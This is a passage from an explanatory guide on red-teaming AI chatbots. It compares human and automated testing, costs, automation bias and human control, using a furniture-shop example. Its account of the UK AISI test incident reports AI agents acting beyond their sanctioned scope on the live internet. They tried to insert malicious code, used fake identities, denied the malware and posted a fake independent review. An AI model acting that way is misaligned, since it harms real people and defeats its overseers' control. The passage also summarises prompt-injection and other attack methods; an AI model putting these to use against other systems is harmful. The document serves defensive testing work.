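The exercise exposed a weakness in threat models that consider only hostile users. ITPro Today reports that one familiar trick failed in all 580 attempts, while questions built on a false assumption often worked. One contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar isn't a significant producer, but the chatbot described its "large reserves of high-quality iron ore". The organisers' summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that people with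 no bad intentions can mislead a chatbot this way, because they chat to it and volunteer their own opinions. A confused customer who writes "since you refund delivery damage within a year" may therefore test the furniture chatbot better than a skilled attacker would.

Readers can't use the results to rank the companies, because some provided research models with little safety training, while others provided complete systems with extra layers of protection. The question bank is meant to prevent this problem by starting with what exactly is being tested.

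Later public exercises in Singapore tested languages that DEF CON had barely covered. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA, the government agency that ran the exercise, held another in 2026. *IMDA's SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares two attempts to make a model reveal protected information. The attempt in English took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while the one in Khmer succeeded at once with a single plain question. This is only one comparison, but testing only in English would have made the protection look much stronger than it was.

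### Who should set the scope

At DEF CON, the public chose among challenges that the organisers had written. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They object that such events let the public judge finished systems but give it no say while developers are building them. They also ask who gets to define a problem. An organiser can choose from at least four groups, and each overlooks different problems.

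| Who sets the scope | What they know | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | What the system is for and what will change next | Faults in the basic design, and anything that would delay release |
| Safety team | Attack methods and earlier failures | Ordinary users, and harms that depend on local knowledge |
| Outside experts | Their subject, or how real attackers behave | How people use this particular product |
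| Affected users | The harms they meet, in their own language and circumstances | Rare attacks that take technical skill |

The weather software case suggests that the product team's blind spot comes from its deadlines. A safety team has less reason to protect the design, but its members' training influences what they look for. Of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 19 had worked only on single-message attacks. Most were doctoral students, so they may not be typical of safety teams in companies. Still, a test limited to single-message attacks would miss a customer who pleads over ten messages and is eventually promised a refund. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

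Outside experts bring knowledge that the developer lacks, but it doesn't always suit the product. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI therapy system that used standard questionnaires supplied by psychologists. The questionnaires were sound, but users grew impatient when an AI system asked them so many questions, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an external team often can't block a release even when it would recommend doing so, though an internal team might never recommend it because of conflicting interests.

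Organisers leave out affected users more often than any other group. Few of the red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* drew on research with users, and they gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. One company did recruit users, but chose particularly aggressive ones to play attackers. Testing can itself hurt the people whom a system may insult or endanger, but they can help set the scope without writing attacks, by describing what has gone wrong for them before and saying which failures would matter most.

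The safety team can draft the scope using the product team's account of what the system can do, and outside experts and users can add to it before testing starts. These groups will disagree about priorities, and no exercise can cover everything, so one named person should make the final choice and sign the scope, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. That person can't drop tests the law requires. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports identify important risks that the team knowingly left untested, and the signed scope is a good place to start that list.

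At the furniture shop, the staff who handle complaints would probably have thought of the bookcase. The manager could ask them for the ten worst things the chatbot might tell a customer, add the promised refund, and send the list to the red teamers with a definition of each failure. The signed page might say that the test covers refunds and safety advice, but only in English because nobody on the staff can score replies in other languages, and that the manager will review it before the chatbot gets access to order records.

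## Comparing human and automated testing by results and cost

Once the scope is signed, the furniture shop's manager has to decide how much of the testing to give to people and how much to software. Several studies have compared the two, with conflicting results, partly because "people" can mean a typical contestant, the best one, or a crowd of hundreds in which somebody nearly always succeeds. An attack program that easily beats the typical contestant may still do worse than the crowd.

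### Scripts and typing on the same puzzles

The largest set of records comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which built the site.

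Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who did everything by hand. These rates treat all of a user's messages on a challenge as one attempt; only 1.97% of individual messages succeeded. Automation was rare. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 5.2% of users, but that figure matches the share of user-challenge pairs (347 of about 6,630).

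Mulla and colleagues inferred whether users had worked manually or with automation from the number, speed and regularity of their messages, with help from a trained classifier and two language models. They did not ask the users. Their first rule labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual. Someone who gave up after three messages would therefore count as a manual failure, which probably lowers the manual success rate. But quick successes on easy challenges also count as manual, so the rule's overall effect is hard to judge.

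A bigger doubt is whether the people who automate are more skilled to begin with. Writing an attack script takes some programming ability and persistence, and a user with both might have done well by hand too. Mulla and colleagues discuss a different selection effect, which is that users automate more often on hard challenges because few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve quickly. Comparing results challenge by challenge deals with that problem, and automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. But some of those rates rest on one or two automated successes, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the script from the skill of the person who wrote it. That would take an experiment in which the same users attack some challenges by hand and others, chosen at random, with scripts.

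Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones. The paper describes manual successes as about 5.2 times faster, although those two medians give a ratio of nearly eight. The difference is partly due to easy challenges that nobody bothered to automate. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages, and manual ones averaged eight. In one example, a script got the secret on its 614th message, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person succeeded on the twelfth message by turning the request into a game.

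In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, less often than fully automated ones (76.9%) but more often than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues recommend a combination in which people find a promising idea and software tries its variations. This approach could still work well despite the lower rate for mixed efforts, because many of those users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand.

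Automated testing on Crucible often meant running a script that a user wrote and kept adjusting. The results suggest that an employee who can program should automate testing once there is a promising approach. They don't show that an off-the-shelf tool would do better than an employee who knows the shop's customers.

### A crowd, three individuals and a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with software more directly. As part of a test of 12 published defences, the researchers held a contest with more than 500 participants. The top seven shared $14,600, and whoever wrote the shortest successful attack on a challenge earned another $200. The researchers also built a search program in which one language model rewrote earlier attacks and another scored how close each had come to working. The program could query the target model up to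 800 times per scenario.

The contest and the program had 29 prompt injection scenarios in common. Contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But only three contestants attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two contestants. An organiser who can attract 500 people to a contest should expect something like the collective result, while one who can hire a single expert should expect something closer to these individual results.

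Nasr and colleagues list several reasons to be cautious about this comparison. In each scenario, the crowd had many independent starts, whereas the program had one. The program's results varied so much between runs that several runs would probably have raised its score. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Counting attempts isn't enough for a fair comparison, because an automated attempt takes almost no resources while a human one takes some thought. They concluded that developers could not yet rely on automated methods alone to expose every weakness.

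### GPT-Red and the contestants it outdid

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a very different result for GPT-Red. The human attacks came from another contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In it, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Each model worked as an agent that could use tools and take actions, such as sorting someone's email. The contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its report to the user. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 worked. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant.

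OpenAI built an internal copy of the contest and set GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% probably describes typical human attacks, since the OpenAI paper calls its measure an average success rate. The share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded must have been higher. Dziemian and colleagues kept 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so contestants must have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. GPT-Red clearly outdid the typical contestant, but its lead over the contestants as a group must have been smaller. People also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most of the other models, because it was added to the contest partway through.

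The two sides also differed in preparation. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for OpenAI's recent production models. The contestants varied in experience, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. They divided their time among dozens of scenarios and 13 models given false names, while GPT-Red worked on one target.

Contestants and GPT-Red could both try an attack, see the reply and revise the attack. GPT-Red could do this without getting tired, and could write code to produce variations. Its query tool could also return information that contestants didn't get, such as the probability the target assigned to each word.

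Repeated queries helped a lot even without special training. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, in the same scenarios. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without querying the target, it roughly matched people's average success rate. When it could query the target, it did much better, though GPT-Red did better still. In a separate set of ten tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the hard ones. OpenAI isn't releasing GPT-Red, but other organisations may get part of the benefit by letting a strong ordinary model see the target's replies and try again.

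OpenAI adds that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. The evidence on novelty is mixed. OpenAI credits an early GPT-Red with discovering a class of prompt injection that uses fake reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that a separate team found a very similar attack at around the same time, although OpenAI says GPT-Red was first. Contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues used fake reasoning in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy the researchers identified. People and software seem to have reached the same idea independently.

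The contest didn't test long conversations, because contestants planted one piece of text and the agent had a single turn to act on it. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that involve back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy, and at attacks that use images. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on both, and on persuading models to break content rules. The furniture shop's manager therefore can't judge from the 84% how well GPT-Red would play a customer who keeps pleading for a refund.

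GPT-Red's skill carried over to at least one real system. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the AI to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price. It also cancelled another customer's order. No human red teamers attempted the same tasks for comparison.

### Professionals and AI agents on a real network

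In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten paid professionals and several AI agents attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The study shows how well AI agents can attack a network, but it doesn't directly show how well they can find failures in an AI model such as a chatbot.

The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others and a separate step checks reports before submission. They scored ten hours of its work and gave more points for flaws that were serious or technically difficult. One version, which combined models from several companies, came second overall, and 82% of its 11 reports were valid. Another version ran on GPT-5 alone and came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals, but only 55% of its 11 reports were valid. Eight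 of the professionals submitted no invalid reports.

The way the software organised the work mattered as much as the model it used. GPT-5 beat only two professionals in a different agent, and in another it came last among the entrants with any findings. Two other agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal. An organiser therefore can't judge a testing tool by which model it uses.

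According to the paper's abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The version that cost $18.21 an hour came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, nearly as much as the professional.

Both figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the work of building ARTEMIS or checking its reports. Nearly half of the cheaper version's reports were wrong. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. The figures also leave out supervision. A member of the research team watched every session and could stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

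Over ten hours, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS used about $182 in fees and made six valid reports, or about $30 each. Paying a supervisor $30 an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, would raise the cost to about $48 an hour, or $80 per valid report. The professionals received $2,000 each, so the two with the most valid findings, 13 each, cost about $154 per finding. ARTEMIS would still be cheaper per finding, but this measure counts a minor misconfiguration the same as a route to full control of a machine.

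The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines remotely through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with such interfaces, reported some smaller faults in the same system and moved on. No professional broke into an old server that modern browsers would not load because its encryption was outdated. Both versions of ARTEMIS did, because they worked from the command line. Lin and colleagues later gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once, so its main difficulty seems to have been noticing what was worth trying.

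Ten people are too few for a reliable ranking, and the IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The agents also ran on models from 2025, so agents running on current models would probably do better. Even so, the study supports using both people and software to test the systems around a chatbot. For the furniture shop, these will include the order records once the chatbot can access them.

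### Cheap attacks and expensive checking

Software can now produce attacks quickly. In May 2026 Dreadnode described an agent that ran 674 attacks on an older model in about three hours, or about one every 16 seconds. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that AI agents typically took about 30 seconds to first break into a deliberately vulnerable system. Neither figure measures how many distinct failures the attacks uncovered.

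A successful attack also costs little. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automated the design of tests for AI assistants that keep long-term memory. Its software writes an ordinary task and an attack, then builds the files and websites needed to run both. More than 30% of the attacks worked, at a cost of less than $0.10 per successful test case.

Human attacks can also look cheap if only prize money is counted. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe awarded $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per success. That figure excludes the cost of running the models and paying the staff who designed the scenarios, and most contestants presumably earned little or nothing.

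But many successful attacks can amount to a single finding. In that contest, 63 of the successful attacks the researchers kept were one person's small variations on a single template, and they worked in 21 scenarios. A developer who paid for each success would have paid for the same idea dozens of times. Someone has to read the successes, discard those counted by mistake and group the rest by cause, which can easily cost more than the attacks.

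### A budget for the furniture shop

Suppose the furniture shop tries both methods, with invented numbers. Software sends the chatbot 10,000 messages, or probes, for $1,000. A judge model flags 500 of the replies, and employees check them at $5 each, for another $2,500. This produces ten distinct findings. Separately, the shop pays outside experts $4,000, which includes checking their own results. They report eight findings, three of which are also on the software's list.

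| | Software | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| Distinct findings | 10 | 8 |
| Cost per finding | $350 | $500 |
| Findings the other method missed | 7 | 5 |
| Cost per finding the other method missed | $500 | $800 |

If the shop has already run the software, the experts may be the better use of the next $4,000, even though their average cost per finding is higher ($800, compared with $350 for the software). The experts would add five findings. A second automated run, at $3,500, would have to add at least five new findings to cost less per finding, which is a lot to expect from the same software with the same instructions.

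Most of the software's cost comes from checking flagged replies. If the probes were free, the cost per finding would fall only from $350 to $250. If the judge model flagged 1,000 replies instead of 500, and the extra 500 were all false alarms, the cost per finding would rise to $600. A manager who wants cheaper automated testing should therefore put more effort into improving the judge model than into finding a cheaper attacker.

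The table gives every finding the same weight. If one expert discovers that the chatbot tells parents not to fix tall bookcases to the wall, that finding alone may justify the $4,000. The shop should compare the lists of findings by the harm they could cause before it compares what they cost.

### Estimating how many failures both methods missed

The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failures remain. The software found three of the experts' eight failures, or 37.5%. If it found the same share of all the chatbot's failures, its ten findings are 37.5% of the total:

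10 × 8 / 3 ≈ 27

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They tag one catch, release it, and count how many fish in a second catch have tags. At the furniture shop, the two testing methods together found 15 distinct failures (10 + 8 − 3). By this estimate, about 12 more would remain undiscovered.

The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. It would be 40 if only two findings had matched, and 20 if four had. People can disagree about whether two findings share a cause, and one such disagreement could move the estimate by several failures.

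The method also assumes that a failure found by one kind of testing is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This is seldom true, because both kinds tend to catch the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. That makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, and because the method divides by the overlap, its estimate of the total will usually be too low.

Failures that neither method could find don't affect the calculation. Suppose the estimate of 27 is right for English, the only language in the shop's signed scope, but the chatbot has another 20 failures that appear only in Vietnamese. The lists and the estimate would be the same, but the true number would be 47.

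Blind spots like this are common. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker model that its developers didn't specifically train or evaluate for languages other than English. Li and colleagues note that unguided software tends to return to the same few combinations of risk and attack, so they give theirs a record of the combinations it has tested too little. In the 400 runs covered by *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, the most reliable model broke in completely in 85% of its attempts. Yet it never reused a password from one service to get into another, so running it more often might not reveal failures that depend on that step. People share blind spots too, as the ten professionals did with the old server.

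The estimate can also come out too high. If the manager shows the experts the software's list and tells them to look elsewhere, the overlap will shrink and the estimated total will grow. The shop therefore has to keep the two groups from seeing each other's results until both have finished. This means paying twice for the findings they share. At $500 each, the three duplicates account for $1,500 of the experts' fee. Many organisers will sensibly prefer to share the list and do without the estimate. Those who keep the groups apart should treat 27 as a likely minimum. That estimate is a good reason to continue testing, but they shouldn't stop just because an estimate is close to the number already found.

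### Matching the test to the tester

Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that it would be useful to know where testing most needs people. The comparisons give a partial answer, favouring software when success is easy to check and the attacker can try many times. The case for people is stronger when an attack depends on a long conversation, or when judging the reply takes knowledge that a judge model may lack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* says human scoring would have been preferable for evaluating its attacker model, but specialists were needed to decide whether some of the replies were harmful.

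The evidence for the rows below varies in strength. Direct comparisons support the rows on variations, planted instructions and networks, while the others are based on known limits of the software or on indirect evidence.

| Kind of test | Who should do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating known attacks after an update | Software | Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model, so each needs many repeats |
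| Trying variations on a promising attack | Software, starting from a person's idea if there is one | Automated efforts solved 69.5% of challenges and manual ones 47.6%, according to Mulla and colleagues, but skill may explain part of the gap |
| Planting instructions in text that an agent reads | Software first, then people | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, according to OpenAI; in the earlier test by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd beat a search program |
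| Testing assistants that keep long-term memory | Software for breadth, with people checking a sample | Li and colleagues report less than $0.10 per successful test case, but made no comparison with human red teamers |
| Attacking the network around an AI system | Both | Professionals and ARTEMIS each found flaws that the other missed, as Lin and colleagues report |
| Holding long, persuasive conversations | People first, with software as an addition | GPT-Red is weak at these, according to MIT Technology Review |
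| Testing in languages other than English | Fluent speakers, with software if it works in the language | The developers in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* didn't evaluate other languages; in Singapore's exercise, one protection was much weaker in Khmer than in English |
| Judging harm that takes specialist knowledge | Experts, though software can write the attacks | *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that some replies needed specialist judgement |
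| Looking for new classes of attack | Both, working separately | A human team and GPT-Red came up with very similar attacks at around the same time, according to MIT Technology Review |

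## Dividing the work so that people keep control

Assigning a test to both people and software doesn't determine how much influence the people will have. Suppose the judge model flags 500 of the furniture chatbot's replies, and the manager gives one employee four hours to check them. The employee has about 29 seconds per reply and will only glance at most of them, but the manager can still truthfully report that a person approved every result.

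### Powers that an organiser can check

In practice, agency for red teamers means being able to change the scope, pursue a hunch, overrule a score, escalate a finding and stop a run. The employee with 500 replies may have the power to overrule a score, but has no time to use it.

Each power red teamers have should leave a record. If they can change the scope, the signed page will show amendments they proposed. This power matters even when software writes every attack, because the software's instructions influence what it finds. If red teamers can pursue hunches, their schedule will include time for it, and the log will contain attacks that came from neither the plan nor the software. If they can overrule the judge model, the results will include both their score and the model's, and show which one counted.

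People need to be able to escalate a finding to a named person who can order a repair or delay a release, without going through whoever has the most to lose from it. The organiser can check whether escalation works by looking for recorded replies. The power to stop a run is the easiest to check, because the organiser can hold an unannounced drill and time how long the person on duty takes to shut everything down.

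An absence of recorded overrides is harder to interpret, because a red teamer who never overrules a score may lack the power to do so or may be working with an accurate judge model. Red teamers with a quota will also accept scores they doubt if accepting a score takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of justification.

### Letting software suggest attacks

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, split red teaming into six tasks and decided for each whether software should do it, assist with it or have no part in it. They based the division on earlier studies of how ordinary users find faults in AI systems and on 15 meetings with three practitioners from online retail.

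| Task | Division | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | Assisted | Software proposes messages; the person uses, edits or ignores them |
| Reading replies and deciding what to do next | Reserved for people | The person continues, changes direction or stops |
| Identifying failures | Assisted | Software flags possible failures and rates their severity; the person confirms or dismisses them |
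| Writing the report | Assisted | Software writes a draft; the person edits and submits it |
| Grouping the reports | Automated | Software sorts them by attack, failure and product |
| Deciding which failures matter | Reserved for people | Practitioners at the company read the grouped reports |

In February 2026, 71 students at a US university used this system to attack a shopping chatbot. Most had never done any red teaming. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the software's help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first.

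Students' mean attack success rate, the share of each student's messages that caused a failure, rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 caused no failures either way.

Students also explored more widely with the software's help, trying an average of 3.3 attack strategies instead of 2.5 and asking about 3.1 kinds of product instead of 2.5. But as a group, they covered every strategy on the researchers' list with or without it. The software mainly led more people to try the rarer strategies, so it would probably help a shop with two testers more than an organiser with hundreds.

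The suggestions narrowed some students' later attempts. Twenty-four students said the software led them to consider attacks they might not have thought of, but six said they became anchored to its ideas. One of the six began writing messages in a similar style, and another wondered whether seeing examples early had been limiting. Of the 71 students, 33 used only suggested messages, 21 used only their own, and 17 used both. Suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for messages that students wrote during the same session, but the difference could be due to chance.

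PersonaTeaming rewrites attacks in the manner of an imagined person. People have more to do at this stage if they use its interactive version and write their own personas. In the automated version, a model invents a persona, scores how well it suits the request, and keeps it if the score is at least as high as the current persona's. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was also one of the six targets.

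Deng and colleagues found that the 11 practitioners who tried the interactive version were less willing to make an attack more harmful when they wrote the persona as "I" than when they described someone else. An organiser who wants severe attacks might therefore ask for personas written in the third person.

Companies that could use these tools helped develop both. Half of the PersonaTeaming researchers work for Apple, and Deng did the work during an internship there. Three of the eight researchers on the student study work for eBay. These links gave the researchers access to industry practitioners, but a trial by people with no stake in either tool would be more convincing.

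### Judgements that people leave unchanged

When the software offered judgements instead of ideas, the students left most of them unchanged. It flagged a possible failure after 275 of the 310 messages they sent with help. For those 275, the students' label for the type of failure matched the software's 96% of the time, and their severity rating matched 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 draft reports without any edits. Reports written with help had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 without it, but the extra length doesn't show that the students thought more. One student said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

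The agreement may be less complete than these figures make it look. The students counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful attacks, so they can't have treated most of the software's flags as real failures. Yet they rated 133 messages as high or critical in severity. When they worked without help, they also gave more messages those ratings (35) than they counted as successes (11). Perhaps they were rating the harm an attack aimed at instead of the harm in the reply. Anyone who sorts such records by severity needs to know which one the ratings measure.

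The higher success rate is also open to question, because the students judged whether their own attacks had worked, and with help they saw the software's assessment first. The rate was higher even for messages they wrote themselves, at 12.9% with help and 4.4% without. The students may have learned from the suggestions, as Park and colleagues propose, but seeing the software's assessment may also have led them to count more attacks as successful. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have an expert score the conversations without knowing which session they came from, which could separate the two effects. The chatbot and the software that assisted the students ran on the same model, so the software may also have shared the chatbot's blind spots.

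Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer aid that monitored the system and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better at the monitoring task. Those who had the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

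Both errors can occur in red teaming. An employee who reads only the replies flagged by the judge model will miss any refund promise it did not flag. An employee may also confirm flags without reading the replies, and so record failures that never happened. The missed promises are harder to discover than the false failures because nobody has a reason to open those transcripts.

Frequent agreement with the judge model doesn't prove that a reviewer is biased, since the model may be right. If the model is wrong about 20 of 200 replies, a careful reviewer would agree with it on about 180. A reviewer who agrees on 192 has accepted at least 12 of its mistakes. The organiser can do this calculation only after measuring the model's error rate independently.

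One remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One made people wait for the advice, and the other showed it only on request. The three designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that adopts such a design should expect complaints, and shouldn't drop it just because staff dislike it.

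An employee who has to read a reply anyway needs little extra time to judge it before seeing the judge model's decision. But if the employee receives only flagged replies, they already know what the model decided, so the shop should mix in conversations that the model passed.

The organiser can also plant a few deliberately wrong scores among those the reviewer sees and count how many the reviewer corrects. This measures automation bias more directly than an agreement rate does, because the organiser knows the right answers. The planted mistakes have to resemble the judge model's real ones. If they are too obvious, the reviewer will catch them and still miss the model's real mistakes.

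Another remedy is to change what the software provides. Park and colleagues distinguish between help that supports people's reasoning and help that does the reasoning for them. They cite a proposal for systems that offer evidence and hypotheses instead of a recommendation. When a reply is doubtful, the furniture shop's software could show the sentence that might be a promise next to the returns policy, without giving a verdict. This seems sensible, but the student experiment didn't test it.

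### What the next person needs to know

The person who has to act on a finding often wasn't present at the test. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail and asked them to examine the students' records. They differed in what they looked at first. One looked for privacy, fairness and policy failures, which their team would escalate however rare they were. Another put severity before frequency. A third started with the most common kind of failure and immediately asked whether the model was at fault or a filter was missing.

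A list of failures was not enough for any of these purposes. The practitioners wanted to see what the test had covered, including unsuccessful attacks, and how each finding came about. They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair. The students' records came from a version of the system designed mainly for single-message attacks. The researchers added longer conversations before the interviews but didn't repeat the experiment with the students.

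The practitioners also asked when the attack strategies in the software that had assisted the students had last been updated, and whether its suggestions were varied enough. One practitioner said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." This is another reason to let red teamers change the scope, because someone who can't change an attacker model's task has little control over it.

Park and colleagues recommend keeping the full message sequence, the reason for the verdict, and the versions of both the target model and the software that tested it. The record should also show which parts the software wrote and what the person changed. Without the judge model's version, the shop might credit a repair for a fall in failures that came from switching to a more lenient judge. The researchers' system lets practitioners see both judgements when the person and the software disagree, so an overruled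 score stays visible.

### A run that nobody was watching

If someone carelessly approves a chatbot's test results, the harm comes later, when the shop relies on them, but an AI agent with internet access can do harm during the test itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, carried out 122 test runs to measure how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

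In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, meaning software whose code is public. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The agent had apparently picked the project because it mistakenly treated it as connected to the task. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review. Willison (2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison about the institute's technical report, includes a timeline of the incident that runs to 34.5 hours.

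AISI says it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In several runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

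AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

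AISI could therefore stop a run, and did so quickly once it knew of a problem, but it had no one in a position to notice the problem in time. People outside AISI prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

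An organiser can't count on the model to stop itself. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A supervisor who read only that reasoning might have let the run continue. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

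AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI's cyber tests no longer have internet access by default. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm even if models don't behave as expected.

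Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends running emergency shutdown drills and making sure operators can stop a test or isolate its systems. It also recommends giving agents login credentials that expire quickly, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The furniture shop's overnight loop is much less dangerous because the attacker model can only type into a chat window, but nobody is awake to watch it. Once the chatbot can read order records, the shop should test a copy whose records contain only invented customers. The loop should shut down automatically if it tries to contact any other system, and an employee on call should be able to stop it without asking the manager.

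### A division of tasks for the furniture shop

The shop could divide its next round of testing as follows. The last column lists signs that people have kept a task in name only.

| Task | Who does it | Reason | Sign that control is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which failures to look for | Staff propose, and the manager signs | Staff know what goes wrong for customers | The scope never changes, although staff propose additions |
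| Writing new attacks | Staff first, then software adds variations | Early suggestions can narrow people's ideas | Every attack in the log began as a suggestion |
| Repeating old attacks after an update | Software | The attacks and the definition of failure already exist | Nobody can say which version of the chatbot the software tested |
| Scoring every conversation once | Software | Staff can't read thousands of conversations | Staff never open a conversation that the software passed |
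| Checking a mixed sample of scores | Staff, before they see the software's score | A visible score can sway the reader | Staff miss most of the planted mistakes |
| Writing up findings | Staff write the verdict and the reason; software adds the transcript and version numbers | The students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unedited | Several reports give the same reason in the same words |
| Escalating serious findings | Any employee, directly to whoever can order a repair | A manager with a deadline may prefer to wait | Employees report findings and get no answer |
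| Stopping a run | The employee on call, backed by automatic limits | Harm can begin while everyone is asleep | The employee needs permission or has never practised |

The shop also has to fit the checking into the hours available. At two minutes each, an employee can read 120 conversations properly in a four-hour afternoon, perhaps 90 that the judge model flagged and 30 that it passed. The employee should choose both groups at random, and the report should state that software alone scored the rest.

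## Recruiting, training and protecting human red teamers

The furniture shop limited its test to English because nobody on the staff could score replies in other languages. An employee fluent in Vietnamese would let the shop test in that language too, but fluency alone doesn't make someone good at getting a chatbot to promise a refund. Organisations that test for more harmful outputs than refund promises also have to look after their testers.
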